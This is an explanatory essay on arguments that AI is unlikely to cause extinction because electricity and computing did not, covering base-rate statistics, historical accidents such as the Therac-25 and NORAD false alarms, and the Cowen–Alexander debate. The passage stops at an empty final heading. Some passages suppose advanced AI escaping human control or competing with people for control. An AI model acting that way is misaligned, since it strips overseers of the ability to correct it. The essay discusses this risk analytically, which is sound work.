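# Appeals to the safety record of electricity and computing in published arguments against AI extinction risk

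## What the argument says and what it needs

An appeal to the record is an argument that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause human extinction, or a catastrophe short of it, because earlier transformative technologies did not. The usual examples are electricity and computing, but some writers also cite fire, the printing press and the steam engine. The argument is a reply to researchers who warn that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. The essayist Scott Alexander (2023), who opposes the argument, gives its shortest version in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*: there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, so the rate at which major inventions do so is about 0%.

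That line uses a standard forecasting method. A forecaster finds a group of similar past cases, called the reference class, and calculates the share in which the event happened, called the base rate. If a builder finished 6 of the last 60 houses late, the base rate of lateness is 10%, and a sensible buyer starts from 10% before considering how the next house might differ. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff's collection of reference classes for AI risk, gives the usual case for the method. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that past cases are much more likely to yield a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the current case, and Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust.

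Most of the past cases in an appeal to the record are general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, used the term for technologies that spread through many sectors, keep improving, and make research in those sectors more productive. They had in mind the steam engine, the electric motor, semiconductors and computers. Economists now often include AI. But they use the concept to study growth, and its definition does not cover danger.

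### Five things to specify

Before an appeal to the record can yield a probability, its author has to settle five things:

1. The sample: which past technologies are in the reference class.
2. The harm: what kind of event, and how large, would count against them.
3. The trial: what one case is, and how long it lasts.
4. The number: what estimate or upper bound follows from the count.
5. The fit: why AI belongs with the technologies in the sample.

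Economists already disagree about which technologies belong in the sample. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey describe a split between scholars who recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution (steam, electrification and, less certainly, information technology) and scholars who accept a much longer list. They favour the longer list, and their own 2005 book has 24 entries, beginning with the domestication of plants, though they concede that the boundary is a matter of degree. Both groups select technologies by how widely the economy uses them, which excludes nuclear weapons. Someone studying the outcomes of dangerous inventions might prefer a different sample, made up of inventions that looked dangerous at the time.

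The historical rate of catastrophes depends heavily on how much harm an event must cause to count. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the machine-learning researcher Steinhardt (2023) compiled wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour, and found 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% a year. With the threshold at 10%, the rate drops to about 0.2% a year. Steinhardt then states the appeal with a threshold for catastrophe. It holds that many technologies have appeared and none has caused a catastrophe in this sense, so the mere presence of technology cannot raise the risk far above the base rate.

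Whether a technology has a clean safety record depends partly on which deaths count against it, so a claim that it has one needs a rule for attributing deaths. Steinhardt lists a war as a war, whatever weapons the armies used. Bekar and colleagues count the three-masted sailing ship as a general-purpose technology and describe the Atlantic commerce it made possible, including the shipment of enslaved West Africans to the colonies. A historian could attribute deaths in that trade to the ship, the traders, or both.

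Counting is simple when the threshold is extinction, since nothing has killed everyone. But if an earlier invention had ended the species, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone who makes the count will find zero, however large the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this observer selection weakens the evidence. A threshold of 10% of humanity largely avoids the problem, because there would be survivors to record the event.

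The argument treats each technology as a trial, but it is hard to say when such a trial begins or ends. A general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge, and Bekar and colleagues point out that it rarely has a definite date of arrival. The electronic computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990, but at no obvious moment. Jovanovic and Rousseau, comparing electricity with information technology, ended the era of electricity in 1930 and began that of computing in 1971. Bekar and colleagues object that many inventions since 1930 would have been impossible without electricity, and that its end date, if it has one, is well in the future. The dates matter because counting computing or biotechnology as a trial with a clean record, when that trial is unfinished, assumes something about the rest of its history.

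### What a count of zero supports

Suppose that each technology in the sample had the same unknown probability p of causing extinction, and that the outcomes were independent. The chance that none of n technologies causes extinction is then (1 − p)^n. There are three conventional ways to estimate p from a record with no extinctions.

One is an upper bound, the value of p at which a clean run of length n would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and any larger p would have made the clean run even less likely. Doctors use a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

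The other two are estimates, and they require a prior, a distribution expressing what someone believed about p before looking at the record. Laplace's rule of succession uses a prior in which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without the event, it gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2), as if the observer had also seen one trial with the event and one without. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 1. It is equivalent to having seen half an event in one earlier trial, and it gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1).

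| Clean trials (n) | Laplace, 1/(n + 2) | Jeffreys, 0.5/(n + 1) | 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 63.2% |
| 24 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

The row for n = 3 applies to an economist who counts only steam, electricity and information technology, and it rules out very little. Even with the 24 technologies of the longer list, the record is compatible with a risk of more than one in ten per technology. A hundred clean trials would still not justify an estimate of "about 0%". The sample would need about 5,000 technologies for the Jeffreys estimate to fall to 1 in 10,000.

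However, these figures are not evidence that inventions are dangerous, because when n is small they come mostly from the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this with a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. An analyst who knows that the old agent harmed 0.15% of patients, and expects the new one to be broadly similar, ends with an estimate of 0.022%. The supposedly neutral priors also differ from one another, and they all put half of their probability on values of p above 0.5. Applied to inventions, this means starting with even odds that a typical invention is more likely than not to kill everyone, which hardly anyone believes.

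Someone might instead believe, before counting, that a major invention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, and hold that belief about as firmly as ten observed cases would justify. After 24 inventions that did not end humanity, this person's estimate would be about 0.03%. The Jeffreys estimate from the same history is nearly seventy times higher, entirely because it starts from a different prior. Freitas-Groff, whose own Jeffreys estimates run from roughly 0.5% to 6%, calls them naive and suggests treating them as something like an upper bound.

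All of the formulas assume that the trials are independent and comparable. The technologies are not independent, because electricity helped make the computer possible and the computer made the internet possible. The twenty-four cases therefore provide less information than twenty-four independent ones would. Comparability is even harder to justify. If the power of technologies to do damage has grown over time, bronze and the water wheel are weak evidence about p for a technology of this century.

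The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Treating the roughly 11,000 years since farming began as 24 trials, one per technology, gives a Jeffreys estimate of 2.0% per technology. Treating each year as a trial gives about 0.005% a year, or 0.23% over 50 years. Steinhardt raises the possibility of measuring time by economic growth instead. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so the period since 1900 would count as much as the 1,900 years before it. Steinhardt doubts that catastrophes have kept pace with output, but leaves the question open.

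### Why AI should be in the sample

There is no formula for meeting the fifth requirement. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that one event belongs to many classes and that its probability can change with the class one puts it in. He argues that this problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. The arrival of AI more capable than people is an individual case, and according to Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, though they can reduce it for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once.

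A writer can accept the safety record of other technologies as evidence and still be worried about AI, as Steinhardt is. Steinhardt grants that the record should lower the starting estimate of AI risk, but then questions how well AI fits the comparison. Steinhardt finds that the causes of past catastrophes either began at a global scale or had a means of reaching it, such as self-replication or coordination. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate, which almost no earlier technology could do. Steinhardt also looks at a second reference class, the extinction of other species. About 34% of mammal species died out between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the main cause was probably the spread of *Homo sapiens*, an adaptable, well-coordinated hunter. Steinhardt forecasts that AI will add 10 percentage points to a 5% chance that some catastrophe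 kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

An opponent can always answer one reference class with another. The LessWrong entry *Inside outside view* traces this complaint to an exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson urged futurists to look for classes of similar cases, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that this leads to "reference class tennis". More usefully, Yudkowsky suggested trusting the method when the past cases differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. The enormous differences between electricity, the printing press and the domestication of plants therefore support the appeal, although it is weakened by the fact that none of them could pursue a goal. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others and comparing them at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach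 a high or low figure.

### Three other arguments from the same examples

The argument discussed so far is an argument from frequency, in which the author counts technologies and infers a rate. Writers also use electricity, printing and the rest in at least three other arguments, and the five requirements apply differently to those.

Some writers argue that past alarms were wrong. *Existential risk I don't get it*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, endorses the view that each new technology has set off a predictable moral panic, with examples such as fears that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. The sample here is warnings, and the event to count is a warning that came true. If such warnings nearly always prove false, a warning about AI is weak evidence of danger. But discounting a warning only returns people to the probability they held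 before hearing it, and the false alarm about elevators does not determine that probability.

Another argument is that new technologies spread slowly and that people make them safe along the way. Factory owners who adopted electric motors had to rearrange their machines and production around them, which took decades. Delays like this give engineers, insurers and regulators time to find and correct faults. Because this is a claim about causes, a single well-documented technology can illustrate it, and the number of technologies listed hardly matters. The argument depends on whether the same mechanism will operate for AI, and on whether a disaster could happen before AI is widely adopted.

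Finally, the economist Tyler Cowen uses the printing press and fossil fuels to argue that nobody can foresee the effects of a new technology. This is a reason to distrust detailed stories about how AI kills everyone, but it is equally a reason to distrust forecasts of safety, including the argument from frequency. An author who uses both arguments has to explain why people can now use the record of past technologies to rule out some effects of AI, when nobody in 1450 could have used it to predict the effects of printing.

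## What the records of electricity and computing contain

An appeal to the record depends on the factual premise that the technologies cited did not cause the harm in question. Electricity and computing have both killed people, and faults in computer systems have produced several false warnings of nuclear attack.

### Electricity

Electricity was dangerous as soon as cities began to install it. In October 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, touched a live wire above a Manhattan street and died among the cables in front of a crowd. Fires were a more constant problem, and insurers, who had to pay for the damage, organised much of the response. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill used insurers' money to open a laboratory in Chicago that tested electrical equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on American appliances. Insurers, engineers and electrical companies agreed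 on the first National Electrical Code in 1897. The code sets rules for safe wiring, and states and cities give it legal force.

Protective devices came much later. A ground-fault circuit interrupter cuts the power within a fraction of a second when current leaks out of a circuit, such as through someone's body. The code first required it around swimming pools in 1968 and extended the rule to outdoor sockets, bathrooms and kitchens over the next two decades. The 1999 edition also required bedroom circuits to have a device that detects sparking in a damaged wire before a fire starts. Because the rules apply mostly to new wiring, many older houses got these devices late or never.

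Electrocutions and electrical home fires together kill roughly 600 to 750 people a year in the United States, or about two in every million. Hanway, Massie and Seebruck (2023), in *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products*, report about 300 electrocutions a year from 2018 to 2020, of which about 100 involved consumer products and happened outside work. Campbell (2022), in *Home Fires Caused by Electrical Distribution and Lighting Equipment*, estimates that wiring and lighting caused 32,620 home fires a year between 2015 and 2019, with 430 deaths. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Electrical Fires (2014-2016)* (2018) gives lower figures of 24,000 fires and 310 deaths a year.

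The decline in deaths is harder to measure. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission notice *Consumers Can Prevent Home Electrical Fires*, 160,000 electrical fires a year killed some 900 people in American homes around 1990. That count included fires from cookers and clothes dryers, which Campbell's category of wiring and lighting excludes, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Electrocution figures are easier to compare. The commission reported about 300 deaths a year in and around the home, as many as now occur at home and at work combined across the whole country, which has a much larger population. Home electrocutions have therefore almost certainly fallen, but these figures do not separate the effect of the interrupters from that of better appliances and wiring.

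The improvement was slow. Seventy-one years passed between the first code and the first requirement for a ground-fault interrupter, and new kinds of protection were still entering the code a century after it began. Progress has also been uneven. Hanway and colleagues found that the death rate from electrocution by consumer products rose from 0.18 per million people in 2011 to 0.28 in 2020, with a peak of 0.35 in 2018. A major reason was a new hazard, fractal wood burning, in which hobbyists use high voltage, often from microwave oven parts, to burn branching patterns into wood. The commission had no reports of deaths from it before 2016, but had 25 in 2019 alone.

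### Computing

Computing has no comparable annual count of deaths. But investigators have studied particular accidents closely, and four of them show a range of ways computers fail.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and X-rays needed a beam about 100 times stronger. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed any correction completed in that time, so the machine fired with inconsistent settings. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested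 a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads on a small spot. The console showed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again.

That patient died five months later. In April the same fault gave a second man at Tyler a massive overdose, and he died on 1 May. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had assured hospitals that the machine could not overdose anyone. After the second accident, the Tyler clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator managed to reproduce the fault. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in May, but clinics kept using it. In January 1987 a different software fault in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a patient who already had terminal cancer, and he died that April. In February 1987 the American and Canadian regulators told the manufacturer to warn clinics against using the machine for routine treatment,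 and the manufacturer later added hardware safeguards. There were only eleven machines, which limited the number of patients at risk.

The Therac-25 case shows two ways a clean record can mislead. An older model, the Therac-20, had a related bug, and the one at the University of Chicago blew fuses whenever a new class of students used it. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that kept the beam off. Its good record was evidence that the circuits worked, not that the software would be safe without them. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first accident. The bug appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly, and the operator had become faster with practice. The risk in each treatment was therefore probably rising before the accident, but the standard formulas for estimating a risk from a count of zero assume that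 it stays the same.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, and caused a false warning. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes screens showing an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, reports that ten fighters took off, and that the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

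The main safeguard was a second source of information. The satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles were working normally and showed none. According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that staff had judged the warning false in under six minutes and that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But according to a later release from the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles that an attack was under way, and Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

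The next false warnings came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines were open, and these had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes what followed. The display at the headquarters of the American bomber force showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. Staff soon stopped believing the data, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking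 for its cause, and the crews started their engines again.

During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, by phone and told him that the Soviet Union had launched 2,200 missiles. Robert Gates, who had worked in the White House, later recounted that Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide called back to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the first call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

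NORAD afterwards changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled warnings, and began checking what it sent out. It also built a separate $16 million site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

Hart and Goldwater said that the United States was in no way close to unleashing a war, since trained people assessed the data at each stage and only they could order a response. Commanders had three levels of emergency conference and never convened the highest, which would have brought in the president. GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements do not flatly contradict each other, because bombers could have taken off by mistake without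 starting a war. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same faults could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. When reporters asked at the time whether the Soviet warning system might pick up an American alert and set off an alert of its own, an American defence official would not rule it out.

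On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery that should have tried to shoot the missile down never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the Patriot's computer handled time. The computer counted tenths of a second and converted the count into a number with limited precision, which caused an error that grew the longer the system ran. The error was 0.0034 seconds after one hour and 0.34 seconds after 100 hours, about as long as this battery had been on. That was enough to shift the area where the radar looked for the Scud by 687 metres.

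The Army already knew from Israeli data that the system lost accuracy after running for eight hours, and it released corrected software on 16 February. It also warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The harm was limited mostly because the error affected one battery's response to one missile with an ordinary explosive warhead.

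On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the main fault was that different parts of the software expected different numbers of inputs. The company's checks missed the fault, and the computers crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million Windows machines went down, less than 1% of the total. The outage disrupted air travel, took television stations off the air and forced hospitals to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. Any deaths would be hard to trace to the outage, because a patient who dies after a cancelled appointment usually dies of the original illness.

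One faulty file crashed millions of computers in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the update. Technicians then had to restore machines that were stuck restarting, and by 29 July about 99% of the usual number were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company had relied on tests from March when it released the update, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The outage is the clearest example here of a failure that spread almost at once, which left very little time to learn from the first few crashes. By comparison, a fire caused by bad wiring is usually confined to one house, and even a defect shared by many appliances causes fires one at a time.

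### Deciding which deaths count

Even the ordinary statistics for electricity depend on a rule for attributing deaths. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counts a death if someone's ladder touches a power line, but not if the person touches the line directly or dies at work. When CPSC changed its rules in the 2000s, its estimate for largely the same years fell from about 170 electrocutions from consumer products a year to about 60.

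The hydrogen bomb raises the same problem on a far larger scale. One of the first jobs of ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, was a calculation for the bomb in the winter of 1945–46. Physicists and mathematicians used several computers in the work that led to the first full-scale test in 1952. The computers' effect on the outcome is unclear. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett showed by hand that the design then in favour was unlikely to work, and ENIAC's results later matched theirs. Scientists might have built the bomb without computers, but probably more slowly.

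Nobody has used a hydrogen bomb in war, so the question concerns deaths that have not happened. If a nuclear war killed a large part of humanity, a narrow rule would count the deaths only against nuclear weapons. A broad rule would count them against every technology that made a necessary contribution. That would include computing, which helped design the weapons and might have produced a false warning that started the war, and electricity, because enriching uranium takes enormous amounts of power. The broad rule has no obvious stopping point, and it counts the same deaths several times.

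An author has to apply the same rule to AI as to electricity and computing. Suppose someone used an AI system to design a virus that killed a billion people. Under the narrow rule, those deaths would count against biotechnology and not AI. An argument that applies the narrow rule to computing therefore supports only the conclusion that AI will not kill people directly, while people who worry about AI usually include indirect routes as well.

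### The records against three thresholds

The table compares electricity and computing against three thresholds: any deaths, the deaths of ten per cent of humanity, and extinction. Ten per cent of humanity is now more than 800 million people.

| Technology | Any deaths | 10% of humanity | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Reached: roughly 600 to 750 a year in the United States | Not reached | Not reached |
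| Computing | Reached: 31 deaths in the Therac-25 and Dhahran cases alone | Not reached | Not reached |

A writer who calls electricity or computing harmless is wrong if any death counts. At the other two thresholds, the premise is true by a wide margin. Even if electrocution and electrical fires killed people worldwide at ten times the American rate, they would take more than 4,000 years to kill 800 million. The premise also holds under a broad rule of attribution. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so blaming all those deaths on electricity, because the arms factories ran on it, would still put the toll well below 10%.

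Critics who answer the appeal with a list of accidents often fail to address its claim, because an economist can say that computing did not end humanity without denying that the Therac-25 killed people. The accidents are more useful as evidence of how technologies fail and how much can be missing from a clean record.

The false missile warnings matter most here, but a tally of outcomes doesn't count them because no war followed. Their peaceful endings are weak evidence that the alarms were safe. If each of the alarms of 9 November 1979, 3 June 1980 and 6 June 1980 had had a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war, all three would still have ended peacefully 73% of the time. The real risk was probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from what people know about the sensors, procedures and staff, and the three peaceful outcomes add very little to it.

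Defenders of the appeal can reply that none of these accidents came near causing extinction. This is plainly right for electricity, the Therac-25, the Patriot and CrowdStrike, whose failures could have killed no more than a tiny fraction of humanity. The reply is more contestable for the false warnings, but it still has some merit, because several other things would have had to go wrong before anyone launched a missile, and even a full nuclear war might have left survivors. Defenders can add that people learned from the failures of both technologies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a similar gradual process to make AI safe.

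The reply is strongest where a safeguard did not depend on the part that failed. In June 1980 a faulty chip corrupted NORAD's messages, but the bomber headquarters also received data directly from some of the satellites and radars, and the chip could not affect that data. The Therac-20's circuits similarly protected patients from faults in its software. But engineers do not always keep such safeguards. The Therac-25's designers left many of them out because they trusted the software. Looking back thirty years later in *The Therac-25*, Leveson found that software often controlled the hardware backups that engineers still fitted.

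## Tyler Cowen's appeal to fire, printing and electricity

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, accepts that earlier technologies did harm but thinks people were right to adopt them. He extended that judgement to AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution. His case rests mostly on how badly people predict what inventions will do, though critics have looked in the essay for a claim about how rarely inventions kill everyone.

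### The March 2023 essay

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is a radical technological change, and most living Americans have never experienced one.
2. Nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels.
3. So nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, and every specific scenario is unlikely, including those in which AI kills everyone.
4. The calm of recent decades will end whether or not Americans build AI.
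5. AI offers immense benefits, so they should go ahead.

Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a new technology, though imperfectly. He thinks nobody can predict the longer-term effects, and he recommends "radical agnosticism" about them. He calls extinction through AI a "distant possibility", like any other future someone might imagine. He argues that destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to tell a story in which everything ends than to explain how a complicated society would adapt. He thinks this is why clever people become pessimistic when they argue about the future for long enough.

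Cowen expects the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because American dominance is already under strain and China might build AI first. He sees no hope of an international agreement when governments cannot even revive the World Trade Organization. AI might also help with other existential risks, he adds. He does support research on making AI safe, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

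The argument fails because the future can be unpredictable without extinction being unlikely. If a hundred possible futures each have a 1% chance and two of them end in extinction, the risk is 2%, and if forty do, it is 40%. Someone who has no idea which future will happen may still have views about what proportion end in extinction, and the history of printing does not help much in estimating that proportion.

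Broad outcomes are also easier to predict than details. Nobody in 1450 could have predicted Martin Luther, but a thoughtful observer might have guessed that rulers would find it harder to control what people read. In a reply to Cowen, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that someone who watched early humans master fire could reasonably have guessed that they would come to dominate the other animals. He thinks the case for AI risk is a similarly broad prediction that something smarter and faster than people, and able to copy itself, will end up in control.

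### The November 2023 column

Cowen returned to the subject in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. His Bloomberg column, reprinted in the Bangkok Post (2023) and Advisor Perspectives, adds electricity to the examples. He writes that printing and electricity had their misuses, but that stopping or even slowing either would have been a mistake, and that AI is only the latest such challenge.

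Hardly anyone would dispute that halting electrification would have been a mistake, but people who think so can still approve of measures that slowed it. After John Feeks's death on the wires in 1889, crews in New York cut down dangerous overhead lines, which left many streets without electric light for a time. The wiring code of 1897 also made installation more difficult. Electrification went ahead despite both measures. The column does not distinguish these delays from a general slowdown.

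Cowen also tells readers that AI is no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war, a comparison that covers a very wide range of risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at about 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, 1 in 10,000 from supervolcanoes and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Nuclear war is also a danger that people invented, so if it belongs on a list of existential risks, at least one past technology has created such a risk, even though the catastrophe has not happened.

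In the column, Cowen is optimistic mainly because he thinks AI will probably lower the total risk, since better science would help people defend themselves against pathogens and other threats. This could be true even if AI were quite dangerous in itself. However, he concedes that there is no scientific way to measure whether the total risk goes up or down.

### What Cowen leaves unspecified

An appeal to the record has to specify five things, and Cowen's two pieces supply very little of that. The sample is a handful of examples, and he gives no rule for choosing them. Cowen's essay (2023) also ran in The Free Press, whose editor introduced it with a slightly different list (fire, the printing press, the car and the internet) and took the point to be that nobody could have stopped them. Swapping the examples makes no difference to that argument, though it would matter a great deal if the argument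 relied on counting cases.

Cowen connects the printing press with the Wars of Religion, the bloodshed of the seventeenth century, and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He calls it a moot point whether the press can be blamed for these, and says that anyone replaying history would choose printing "in a heartbeat". His test is therefore whether a technology did more good than harm, and a technology can pass it even after contributing to tens of millions of deaths.

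That is a sensible way to judge printing, but it does not work for extinction. The people who now judge the press worthwhile are those who gained most from it, and they were born long after the wars it helped to cause. Extinction would leave no later generations to benefit. Printing's success on this test is also no evidence about how likely AI is to kill everyone, because the test does not measure the risk of catastrophe.

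The printing example also spans a very long period. Mao's little red book appeared in the 1960s, about five centuries after Gutenberg began to print. If effects that distant count as part of printing's record, electricity and computing are still very early in theirs.

Cowen gives no probability, but he says in the column that zero is obviously the wrong answer. He groups AI with the older technologies because all of them are radical changes with unpredictable effects. That is reason enough to group them in an argument about prediction. An argument from frequency would also need a reason to expect a system that can pursue goals to be about as dangerous as a printing press, and he doesn't offer one. But he never says that extinction is unlikely because no earlier invention caused it, so it would be unfair to criticise him for making a bad argument from frequency.

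### Alexander's three readings

Scott Alexander calls Cowen's reasoning the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference that because nobody can predict anything about the situation, it will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he considers three candidates for a better version of the argument and rejects them all.

In one version of the argument, things very rarely kill humanity, so only a strong argument should move anyone from a very low estimate of the risk, and uncertainty means no such argument exists. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, and no starship has ever harmed anyone, but it would still be absurd to conclude there was nothing to worry about.

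The starship shows that uncertainty is not a reason for calm, but it is less fair as a comparison with AI. The ship arrives complete from somewhere else, while people design AI systems, test them and use weaker versions before building stronger ones. Someone who thinks this experience will carry over to more capable systems has evidence about AI that nobody could have about the starship. But they are then relying on what people know about AI, and Cowen advised people to stop arguing on those terms.

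Another version of the argument is that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so its probability must be small. Alexander lists things the aliens might want: to study humanity, to convert it, to buy uranium for the ship's reactor, to settle on Venus. With a hundred entries, the chance that they kill everyone seems to be 1%, and with more than two hundred it falls below 0.5%. The method fails because the entries need not be equally specific or equally likely. Alexander thinks this version is close to what Cowen meant by calling all possibilities distant.

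In the remaining version, anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the first weeks of COVID-19, when, by his account, doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and told the public not to worry. The lack of studies was equally consistent with a virus that spread easily. Cowen never says that unproven risks are zero, so this is the least likely of the three versions to be his view.

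Alexander estimates a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, and he fairly complains that "distant possibility" could mean almost anything from 1% to 33%. But he also says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, which cannot be right in general. AI might kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little, and these cannot all have a probability of 50% because only one of them can happen. The result of Alexander's rule depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is his own objection to the list of alien motives.

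### A hundred inventions against a dozen species

Alexander's best-known objection compares the hundred inventions that did not kill humanity with a different set of cases. He writes that an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, as when *Australopithecus* led to *Homo habilis* and *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and that the new species wiped out its predecessor each time. Under the Jeffreys prior, the estimated chance of extinction is 0.5% based on the inventions and 96% based on the species.

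This is reference-class tennis, and Alexander says the only way to win is not to play. He means that choosing between the two classes requires an argument about AI, and that anyone who has such an argument could have started from it. He still accepts some arguments from base rates, such as doubting that an untested drug cures cancer because most things don't. In that case, people broadly agree on what the drug resembles.

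The count of species is much shakier than the count of inventions. Everyone agrees that no invention has killed humanity, but the claim that each successor wiped out its predecessor goes well beyond the fossils:

- **Overlap.** Fred Spoor, Meave Leakey and colleagues reported in 2007 that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* had lived in the same part of Kenya for almost half a million years.
- **Other causes.** *Homo erectus* survived on Java until a little over 100,000 years ago and probably died out before modern humans arrived. A change of climate, which replaced open woodland with rainforest, may have been responsible.
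- **Gradual change.** Some of the older species may have evolved into their successors, in which case nobody was wiped out and the names mark stages of a single population.
- **Interbreeding.** Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, but people outside Africa still get roughly 2% of their DNA from them. Researchers disagree about how much competition, climate and small numbers each contributed.

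The sample is also flawed. Almost every species that has ever lived is extinct, so a list of ancient species will show an extinction rate near 100% over a million years or more, whatever killed them. Chimpanzees are less intelligent than humans and have survived alongside them, although their numbers are shrinking and their survival depends on humans. They are missing from the list because humans did not descend from them.

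None of this weakens Alexander's point much. He offered the second count to show how easily someone can produce the opposite answer, and his own estimate is a third of what that count implies. The outcomes for inventions are certain, but it is doubtful whether tools are a good guide to AI. The species cases do involve a contest between more and less intelligent beings, though their outcomes are unclear. Which class fits better depends on whether advanced AI will remain a tool that people direct or will compete with them for control, and the two sides already disagreed about that before anyone made these counts.

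### Cowen's answer

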